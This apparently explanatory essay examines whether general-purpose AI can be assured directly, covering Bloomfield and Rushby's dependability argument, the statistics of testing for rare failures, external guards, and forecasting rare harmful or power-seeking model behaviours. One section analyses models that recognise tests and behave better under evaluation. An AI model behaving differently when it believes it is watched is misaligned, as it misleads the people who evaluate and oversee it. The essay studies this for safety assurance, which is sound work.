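# Can general-purpose AI be assured directly, or only the system that contains it?

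## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

In the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems, assurance means justified confidence that a system will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated rate. Regulators ask for it before such a system goes into service. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can supply it for large language models and other general-purpose AI models, which learn their behaviour from very large bodies of data. People now use these models to write software, book travel and handle correspondence. One group of engineers works in the tradition of dependability, the umbrella term in critical-systems engineering for safety, security, reliability and related properties. They hold that nobody can supply strong assurance for the model itself, so confidence has to come from the containing system. This system includes everything around the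 model that limits or checks what it can do, such as other software, permissions, people and procedures.

The main proponents of this position are Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, a research institute in California. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a report last revised in June 2025, gives the fullest statement of it. Shorter papers from 2024 and 2025 restate parts of it, not always with the same strength. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a paper for a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks, they say that they use AI but are neither AI researchers nor developers, and they count themselves among the first people to propose structured safety cases.

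### Assurance in aviation and nuclear engineering

An assurance case is an organised set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to justify confidence in a system. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. A top claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any test result to support directly, so engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support each one (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019, *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*).

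The practice took its present form in Britain. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a set of slides by an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, traces its history. Until the mid-1970s, British workplace safety relied on detailed rules that legislators had added in response to individual events. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal and left the means open, so operators had to show why an activity was safe. After the 1988 accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, offshore operators had to submit a safety case. The case must demonstrate that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

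UK nuclear practice requires two separate justifications for a product. The manufacturer has to show that it followed best practice in building the product, and people independent of the manufacturer have to test and analyse it. Stroud doubts that either justification can easily be applied to machine learning. He asks what would count as good practice in making a learned component, and whether independent checks could go beyond black-box testing, which covers only inputs and outputs.

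A finished assurance case should state how safe the system is and how much confidence that judgment deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safety figure is a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for 20 hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong in roughly one of every twenty such judgments. If either the safety or the confidence is too low for the severity of the hazard, the engineers may have to change the design.

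Engineers have two broad ways of reaching such figures. Fault avoidance means building a component with few or no faults, and showing that this is so. Fault tolerance means detecting and correcting the effects of faults before they cause the system to fail. Engineers often do this with a guard, which checks another component as it runs and intervenes when a safety condition is about to be broken. For example, the protection system of a nuclear reactor measures a few flows, temperatures and pressures and shuts the reactor down when they leave the permitted range, without a detailed model of the core. Much of the dispute about AI concerns these two approaches, since training a model to behave well is an attempt at fault avoidance and a guard outside the model is a form of fault tolerance.

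Critical-systems engineers also judge safety for a whole system in its setting. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is because a hazard is a way of harming something in the system's environment, so nobody can list a mechanism's hazards without knowing where it will operate. Software must still meet general quality standards, as the metal in an aircraft part must, but meeting them is not enough to make an aircraft safe. Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that much of the discussion of AI assurance was about this kind of general quality.

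Their paper sets out the traditional process in eight steps. The right-hand column below gives the obstacle they see for a general-purpose learned model, except in the last row, where the obstacle follows from the others.

| Step | What engineers do, with examples from flight control | Obstacle for a general-purpose learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the setting: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the people involved | The model's developer does not know the setting |
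| 2. System requirements | State what the system must achieve, such as holding altitude within a range | The uses are too varied to state |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Search for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command | Hazards depend on the unknown setting |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates; for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe | As for step 3 |
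| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including hazards that the protections themselves introduce | As for step 3 |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system is to work | Training, and not a design, produces the behaviour |
| 7. Verification | Show that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements | Nobody knows well enough how the model works in a given instance |
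| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the previous steps suffice | The case inherits every gap above |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the aviation industry relies mostly on code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of program text) and testing. They trace all the failures to step 5, and often from there to earlier steps. In their example, the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

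### The premises and the conclusion

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Strong assurance of a critical system requires an understanding of how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety demands. Testing cannot replace that understanding.
2. A large learned model does not permit such understanding, because training on examples produces its internal workings and nobody can analyse them in the necessary detail.
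3. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot know the hazards of the settings in which others will place it.
4. Therefore confidence in a system that includes such a model must rest on the containing system.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state the first premise most plainly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they write that testing is not enough. The aviation record supports this premise less than it may seem to. It suggests that verification based on understanding works very well for conventional software, but it cannot show that nothing else would work. The premise therefore also depends on a separate argument about how little testing can establish when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

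The clearest source for the second premise is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). Developers train a network on examples in the hope that it will work on all similar cases. Bloomfield and Rushby see no way to provide strong assurance that it will, because the network is opaque and tests can cover only a fraction of the possible inputs in feasible time. They accept that mathematical proof can verify small networks. They also describe the difficulty as a current one, and in the long term they hope for language models with explicit models of the world that people can check. The premise would therefore no longer hold if researchers learned to interpret large models well enough.

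The third premise is independent of the second. A network that recognises obstacles for a car is opaque even though its setting is known, and a model that people understood completely would still have unknown hazards if its users could put it to any purpose. But the third premise applies mostly to the model's developer. A company that builds a logistics tool on the model can describe the tool's setting and analyse its hazards, which is why the conclusion moves the burden of proof to the deployed system. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer developers a partial solution in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommending that they work through representative applications in detail so that general commitments can build on that experience.

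The conclusion applies only to strong assurance. A critical system needs orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday one, and ordinary testing may satisfy someone who uses a model to draft letters. The conclusion also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that engineers can assure the containing system. Without it, the first three premises lead to the bleaker result that nobody can assure the system at all.

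That missing premise holds better for some systems than for others. In the 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems along a line from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car, at the near end, contains plenty of conventional engineering, so guards can be placed around the learned parts. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, come next, since their hazards can be identified from that purpose. Further along, a language model supplies most of the function and the rest is little more than a wrapper, and they expect that the checks there will often need AI as well. At the far end are generic models that act through a computer screen on any office task. They concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for these models. The argument against direct assurance, meaning assurance claimed for the learned model itself from its training,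 testing or inspection, is equally strong all along the line, but the remedy gets steadily weaker towards the far end.

### From expert systems to language models

The position is older than deep learning. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, dealt largely with expert systems, programs that reason from rules drawn from human specialists. Rushby proposed separating the competence users want from the minimum they can accept. For serious uses, he thought, "formal guarantees" about how badly a system could perform might be the deciding factor. His example was a program for loading aircraft. It might usually fit in as much cargo as an experienced quartermaster, with no proof that it always would, but be guaranteed never to put the plane's centre of gravity outside the allowed range. An engineer can check that property on any loading plan, whatever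 produced it, and an external guard relies on the same kind of check.

Rushby proposed external limits on AI in 1988, but he also wanted the AI itself to become intelligible. He recommended that critical applications abandon rule-based systems whose rules are not based on an explicit causal model of their subject. The later hope for language models with checkable world models continues this idea of intelligible AI.

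Work on autonomous vehicles raised the question for machine learning. In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues outlined an assurance case for an experimental vehicle. Traditional engineering would reduce the trust placed in any one learned component through diversity (using differently built components) and defence in depth (using several layers of protection). They wrote that they did not know whether this was practicable for systems based on machine learning. They also applied conventional analysis to YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and unchecked operations that could load incorrect weights into the network. The conventional software around a model therefore needs to be assured too.

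Two years later Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, under contract to Dstl, the UK defence laboratory. In one template, an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard surround a learned component. Another justifies confidence in a learned sensor directly, using evidence from trials and from how its developers built it. The templates also record "defeaters", explicit reasons for doubting a claim, which the finished case must answer. At this stage the group used both direct and external evidence.

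The 2024 papers extended the argument to general-purpose models and to the safety frameworks that companies and governments were then publishing. Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. They found weak assurance methods, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and mitigations that consisted of adjusting the model. They compared such mitigations to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They made one exception, for research on "guaranteed safe" AI, but objected that even this addressed only three of the eight steps.

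### The moderate version and the strong version

The moderate version of the argument places views on a spectrum. At one end, the dependability perspective holds that learned components are not predictable enough to assure, so engineers must put safeguards around them. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective allows some assurance for learned components that developers have suitably analysed, tested, augmented or restricted. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and potential value in combining them. They say they concentrate on the dependability end and invite others to work on the rest.

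In Bloomfield and Rushby's design for a self-driving car, several simple emergency systems each cover a narrow set of driving conditions, and a selector decides which should be active. The selector probably has to use machine learning, but because its task is simple, they suggest that the trustworthiness perspective may provide adequate assurance for it. Read this way, their argument is that the larger and more opaque a component is, the less the safety claim should depend on it.

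Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, draw a related distinction in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* between demanding that an AI be safe and demanding that people use it safely. Their example is a modern car whose cameras and image analysis support four functions: adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance. Only lane assistance and collision avoidance are truly safety functions. They would let AI handle the other two, where it makes driving smoother. For lane assistance they propose a cable in the road that sensors on the car can follow, and for collision avoidance they propose radar or lidar (ranging by laser) with simple rules. If the AI then misbehaves, the collision system brakes. The unnecessary stop is a reliability problem, and reliability needs much less rigorous assurance than safety.

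The example shows how a design can remove a learned component from the safety argument entirely, but only if somebody lays the cable and a simple sensor can detect the dangerous event. Winther and Fredriksen describe their example as simplified and consider only systems that control physical processes. They accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and they treat safe AI as one means to the safe use of AI.

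Bloomfield and Rushby make the strong version of the argument, which treats the contrast as a choice between the two. They borrow the Norwegian terms in a two-page position paper of October 2025, written for a workshop in São Paulo. They call "aligning" opaque AI systems (training them to have the goals and dispositions that people want) an intractable problem. They say policy makers should direct regulation at the deployed system and its application, and should require or reward external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. They conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". They also dismiss existential risk from AI as a remote concern, but their premises do not depend on that opinion.

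The premises do not support this advice. They concern what people can justifiably believe about a model, and a model may behave better after training even if nobody can put a defensible number on the improvement. The position paper calls internal tuning welcome and necessary, though insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby's design for cars gives another reason to doubt the advice. Between the main driving system and the emergency brake they place a layer that uses machine learning. They accept that nobody can assure this layer to the dependability standard, but they include it because it reduces how often the brake has to act. A better-aligned language model would likewise reduce how often the guards around it have to act. To justify stopping work on alignment, one would have to show that the same effort would improve safety more if put into architecture, and the position paper makes no such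 comparison. Its argument does make it fair to ask alignment researchers how much confidence their methods justify and on what grounds.

Other safety engineers consider the whole system but still examine the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases (2025)* combines a safety case for the whole system with particular attention to the hazardous behaviours that emerge from frontier models. It applies to both narrow and general-purpose AI.

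The 2026 statements of the argument come from the circle around Bloomfield and Rushby. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator with its authors' names removed, examines how regulation could allow AI to be used safely in nuclear operations. Stroud presented that work in May 2026 to Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, which studies dependable computing, and thanked Bloomfield and Rushby in his slides. Bloomfield has also worked at Adelard, so the agreement among these sources reflects one continuing school of thought more than independent confirmation.

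Stroud restates the first premise almost unchanged, saying that confidence requires understanding and that nobody can provide genuine assurance without it. His conclusion is closer to the moderate version, that AI "cannot be made trustworthy by AI alone". His slides also list unanswered questions, including how he would assure an AI and how he would assure a system based on one.

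## Why can testing alone not show that a model is safe enough?

The claim that testing cannot replace understanding depends on a calculation about rare failures. Two pairs of engineers published versions of this calculation in 1993, when the hard cases were aircraft and reactors. Parts of it apply less well to language models than to flight computers.

### How much a clean test run proves

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that runs under test for n hours without failing. They assumed that failures come at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. For any given rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing else about the program can begin by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The n clean hours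 then count against the high rates, and the observer's belief in each rate becomes proportional to e^(−λn). Averaging the chance of survival over those beliefs gives:

chance of t more hours without failure = n / (n + t)

For another n hours the chance is 1/2. For another 10n hours it is 1/11, or about 9%.

Anyone who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore first watch it run that long without failing, which takes about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Even odds are a low standard, and 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours requires a test three times as long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion without using a prior. They calculated that if a system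 had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, a test of 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a uniform prior is unrealistic, so they also tried observers with definite prior beliefs. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. In one of their examples, the observer can conclude that the system meets this requirement only if they already put the chance at about 46% before the test, so testing adds only about four percentage points.

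Finding and fixing faults during testing does not remove the limit. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program would meet the aviation target after 23 removals, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli did concede that the testing time is manageable in one case, when a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run them much faster than they arrive. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing. They set such systems aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second. Language models fit this case better than flight controllers do, since a developer can run separate requests in parallel on many machines. For language models, computing time is often a smaller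 obstacle than choosing the right trials and judging the results.

### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft software enters service without 114,000 years of testing because assessors know how engineers designed and built it. That knowledge can justify a prior confidence p, which is the probability, before testing, that a component has no relevant faults. A component without such faults never fails, so the probability that a component runs for any given period without failing is at least p.

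Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to combine p with a clean test run. Let x be the chance that the component would pass the n-hour test if it did have faults. Its chance of passing the test and then surviving 10n more hours would be x¹¹. Bayes' theorem then gives, for a component that has passed:

chance of 10n more hours without failure = (p + (1 − p)x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p)x)

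Nobody knows x, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the worst prediction. If x is near 0, the test would have exposed the faults. If x is near 1, the faults cause failures so rarely that they will probably stay hidden in the next period too. The worst case lies between these extremes, at an x of about 0.78 when p = 0.95. The chance of 10n more clean hours is then about 0.96, compared with 0.09 for the observer who knew nothing. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no other spread of belief about the faulty case gives a lower chance.

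The formula gives these worst-case values for other levels of prior confidence:

| Prior confidence p | Chance of n more clean hours | Chance of 10n more clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Almost all the long-range confidence comes from p. An assessor with p = 0.95 could already claim 0.95 confidence before the test, and the clean run adds about one percentage point. Testing is still worthwhile because it limits how high the failure rate is likely to be if the system does have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine someone who is 90% sure that a piece of avionics has no catastrophic faults, but thinks any faults it does have might bring down one flight in a hundred. No regulator would accept that risk, but a modest amount of clean testing makes such a high failure rate very unlikely.

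Bloomfield and Rushby use the tenfold extension to explain how an aircraft can enter service. The target covers about a billion hours over the life of the fleet, but the fleet may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support that first year. A first year without failures then supports a second stage that brings the total to a million hours, and three more tenfold steps reach a billion. They call this bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, by Bishop and colleagues, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over the next period.

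Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping that starts from tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that bootstrapping is sound only with a justified p. They also accept his point that early users face more risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethical as long as the early risk is also tolerable.

Justifying p is hard even for conventional software. One argument is that the same organisation has used the same process to make similar, fault-free products. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, n successes in n attempts support a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Reaching 0.95 takes 18 comparable products with no failures, and even then nobody can be certain that those products were faultless. Strigini and Povyakalo partly relax the requirement of faultlessness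 by letting p also cover products whose failure probability is very close to zero.

For a large language model, p in the strict sense is close to zero for many kinds of harm, because the faults are already known. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that a model that usually refuses a request can still give harmful instructions if asked enough times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly concludes that, because self-driving software has already had fatal failures, assessors should assume some minimum failure rate above zero and aim for "safe enough" instead of perfect. An assessor could still try to justify a high p for a narrower claim, such as a negligible rate of one specified harm. That would take evidence about how the model works, which inspection may or may not be able to provide.

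### Three million trials of a language model

Suppose a developer has no prior confidence in a model and wants 95% confidence that it causes at most one serious failure per million requests. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no serious failures in N randomly chosen requests would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about three million. The developer would therefore need to test the model on about three million randomly chosen requests and see no serious failures.

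The same arithmetic applies at every level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby grade assurance as weak, modest, strong or exceptional according to the failure rate it can support. They suggest exceptional assurance for existential risks, but describe all their assignments of levels to risks as speculative.

| Assurance | Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Time for one copy, at an hour per trial |
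|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 340 million years |

Real systems have had requirements like the one in the bottom row. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains whose required failure probability was below 10⁻¹² per hour. They also cite British nuclear guidance of the time, which barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

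Running three million trials on a language model is feasible, but they support the result only under demanding conditions. The first is that the test requests match the real mix of uses. If one real request in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 1% of these, those failures alone reach the limit of one failure per million, and the test detects none of them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that using a system "randomly" is not the same as sampling accurately from its operational profile, which is how often different demands arise in service. A general-purpose model has no fixed use and therefore no single profile, and its mix of requests changes as people discover new uses.

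Someone also has to recognise the failures. At a minute each, three million answers would take people about 25 working years to read, which a large company could pay for, but three billion would take 25,000 years. An automatic judge is cheaper, and if it misses half the failures at random, the developer can compensate by doubling the number of trials. Extra trials don't help with the greater danger, which is a kind of failure that the judge always misses, such as plausible but wrong medical advice in a field where the judge is no more reliable than the model.

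The test results also support the bound only if the model stays the same. If testing finds one serious failure and the developer doesn't change the model, about 4.7 million trials with only that failure would still support the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the number of tests needed after a failure as astronomical, which is an overstatement for a single failure at this level. In practice, though, a developer who finds a serious failure will retrain the model or change its instructions, and the changed model may have new faults. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a repair except by running the repaired software for a long time.

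The standard calculation treats trials as independent, which is doubtful when an agent carries memory from one task to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence. An assessor can therefore drop that assumption, but still needs representative requests and a sound judge.

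### Many rare faults

A system is heavy-tailed when much of its risk comes from a very large number of separate, very rare faults. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat the usual way of improving self-driving cars, which is to drive until something fails, fix it and repeat.

Suppose two systems each fail once per million requests. The first has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million requests. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion requests. Both developers run 100 million test requests, see about 100 failures, and fix every fault they find. The first developer finds about 63 of the 100 faults, and fixing them cuts the failure rate by nearly two thirds. In the second system, nearly every failure comes from a different fault, so the developer fixes about 100 of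 the 100,000 faults and cuts the failure rate by about 0.1%.

Conventional software can behave like the second system. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also tabulate the debugging of a command and control system, in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

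The three-million-trial bound still holds with a heavy tail. If the trials are representative and the model is unchanged, a run without failures limits the total failure rate, however many faults contribute to it. But the developer can no longer assume that fixing each reported failure makes the model much safer. Small test sets may also miss the worst outcomes. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which are too rare to appear in most samples but matter more than the outcomes that do appear.

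### Does deployment supply the missing trials?

According to Jones and colleagues, language models in service already handle billions of requests a day. At one billion a day, three million requests take less than five minutes and three billion take three days. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all airplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights over the type's lifetime. A popular model can therefore handle that many requests in a day, which makes the argument from 114,000 years of testing much weaker.

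This reply works for common harms that somebody records. A developer can use live traffic to estimate how often a model gives a recognisable type of forbidden answer, with far more precision than any laboratory test would allow. Rare and serious harms are more difficult because developers often do not find out what happened after the model gave its answer. A month without reports may only mean that nobody connected the harm to the model. Commercial aviation has a legal framework for reporting and investigating every incident, and without something similar for AI, much of a model's use produces no usable evidence.

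Developers also get this evidence only after they have decided to release. A developer who has no justified prior and expects ten times as much use in the next period again has only a 1/11 chance of seeing no failure in that period. That risk may be acceptable if a failure means an embarrassing answer, but not for a system in which one failure would be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby exclude such systems from any strategy that depends on recovering from failures and learning from them.

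An overall failure rate can also hide local problems. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 of the billion daily requests, and the model fails seriously on one in 1,000 of them. The hospital has a serious failure every day, yet this adds only one in a billion to the overall rate. The hospital therefore should not be satisfied with the overall rate, even if the developer is.

Updates are another problem. In a mailing-list post about evidence from road mileage (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Koopman wrote that every software update or change in the operating environment potentially invalidates previous experience. Some of the old evidence may still be usable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a setting where adverse scenarios are rarer. An assessor starts with 80% confidence, which rises to 84% after 200 clean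 scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, where it levels off however many more are added. That limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, including beliefs about how the two settings compare. For a language model, the equivalent belief would be that a new version is no worse than the last, which is hard to defend if nobody knows what the retraining changed.

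### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The calculations so far treat each trial as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each trial. For every test request, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that have never produced a harmful answer may still have different probabilities of doing so, such as one in 100 and one in 10,000. The researchers use the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict how high they would be in a larger set of requests.

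They convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Here Q is the score that one request in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger n.

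In the main experiments, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05 on the probability scale, but the questions were multiple choice, and the model may act differently in open-ended work.

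This is progress on the problem described by Littlewood and Strigini, who thought software especially hard to predict because its failures come from particular combinations of events, with no measurable stress building up beforehand. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, and these can provide a graded warning before the first failure. The method still assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tested range, which the test data can't establish. This assumption partly replaces the prior confidence used in the earlier calculation. It would fail if a behaviour appeared only after a rare trigger and left no trace in the ordinary scores.

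Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones takes six. They think the method would work over that range, but checking this would take millions to billions of requests. They also drew test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Because a third of the forecasts were too low, the method is better suited to finding problems that need attention than to certifying that a rate is below a limit. Jones and colleagues recommend adding estimates of uncertainty.

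### When the model can recognise a test

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. Engineers meet this assumption for a flight computer by closely reproducing its real inputs. But the text given to a language model in a test may contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. If the model responds to those clues by behaving better, the test will overstate how well it behaves in use.

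Suppose a model fails at rate r when it does not recognise a test, never fails when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises a share d of the tests, its measured failure rate is (1 − d)r, while its failure rate in real use is r. At d = 0.9, three million trials without a failure support a bound of only one failure in 100,000 in real use. A bound of one in a million would require 30 million such trials, and the number required grows without limit as d approaches 1.

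The simple case is also optimistic, because it assumes that a model is as likely to recognise a harmless test as a dangerous one. The scenarios most likely to provoke serious misconduct are often the most contrived, so a model might recognise those and miss the harmless ones. The average value of d would then look reassuring even though the tests for serious misconduct provided almost no evidence. To correct for this, a developer would have to know how often the model recognises those tests in particular. Counting how often the model mentions being tested gives only a lower limit, since it may notice without saying so.

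Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, mainly to match the real mix of requests. Replaying real requests would also remove many of the clues that a model is being tested. This method works best for questions and answers. An agent that sends payments or changes files needs a simulated world for testing, and the simulation can contain such clues even when the request is genuine.

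## Can examining the model itself supply the missing confidence?

Strong assurance needs prior confidence as well as testing. A developer might hope to gain that confidence in a learned model by inspecting its workings, proving theorems about it or controlling its training. This is difficult because the workings are opaque and a general-purpose model has no fixed task to judge them against.

### Where the engineering process breaks

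Bloomfield and Rushby's process covers the setting, requirements and hazards in steps 1 to 5, then specification and verification in steps 6 and 7, and ends with the assurance case. The self-taxiing aircraft in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) shows where a learned component causes trouble. The aircraft is unmanned and has a camera on its wing. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centreline, and on which side. Conventional software then steers the aircraft.

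The first five steps go much as they would for any aircraft. The environment is runways and taxiways, by day and night and in different weather. The aircraft has to follow the centreline, and a major hazard is running off the side or the end. Engineers can therefore limit how far it may stray from the line and check that staying within this limit keeps it from running off the side.

The difficulty begins at step 6. Engineers can specify that the network should report the true distance, but they cannot describe how it should work this out from the 216,000 numbers that make up an image. At step 7 they would have to show that the answer is close enough on every image the camera might produce, but without an account of how the network works, they have only the results from images they have tested.

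A language model has the same problem at steps 6 and 7, and its developer is already stuck at step 1 because there is no equivalent of the runway. Hazard analysts usually work through a list of prompts, such as what might happen if an output is late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need additional prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is offensive". A company that builds a medical advice service can use each prompt to work out how a patient might be affected. The model's developer can ask whether an answer is false, but cannot say what a false answer would lead to.

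Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the two obstacles opacity and under-specificity, the gap between what people want from an AI and the concrete specification its developers work from. He considers hazard analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with a single purpose, but says developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid defining a purpose. Even when deployers know their own setting, he adds, they often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely a harm is. Leaving the analysis to deployers therefore solves the problem of the unknown setting but can make opacity worse.

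The two obstacles are harder to separate for some narrow systems. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, distinguish safety problems that come from a difficult task from those that come from a particular learning technique. A self-driving car has one purpose, but nobody can describe everything that might happen on a public road, and this would be true even if the car had no learned parts. Steps 1 to 5 can therefore be hard for narrow systems too. The car's maker can restrict it to certain roads and weather, but a model's developer could impose similar restrictions only by giving up much of the generality that makes the model useful.

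### What verification would have to show

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, which they call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification satisfies the requirements, and correctness means that the finished product matches the specification. For innocuity, engineers must show that anything in the product beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. For example, a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library of them, including functions the product doesn't use.

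Innocuity is a particularly demanding test for language models. A hospital that wants a program to summarise patient notes may build it on a model that can also write poetry, give legal advice and produce malicious code. Almost everything the model has learned is then an unrequested part of the product. In conventional software, engineers isolate the critical parts so that faults elsewhere cannot affect them, and only those parts need the highest level of assurance. The parameters of a trained network are not isolated from one another in this way.

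Controlling the training data tells a developer only a little about what a model will learn. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system that might decide unfairly on the basis of race. Its developers could remove race from the data, but the network might infer it from something else, such as zip codes. They suggest assigning race at random during training instead. That would teach the network that the label is uninformative, but it is unclear why it would stop the network from using zip codes. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call the resulting reasons for confidence weak. Companies that build on a ready-made language model cannot use this method because the model is already trained.

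### How much does interpretability explain?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that these researchers have made progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but consider this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". Results published in 2024 and 2025 show roughly how much understanding is still missing.

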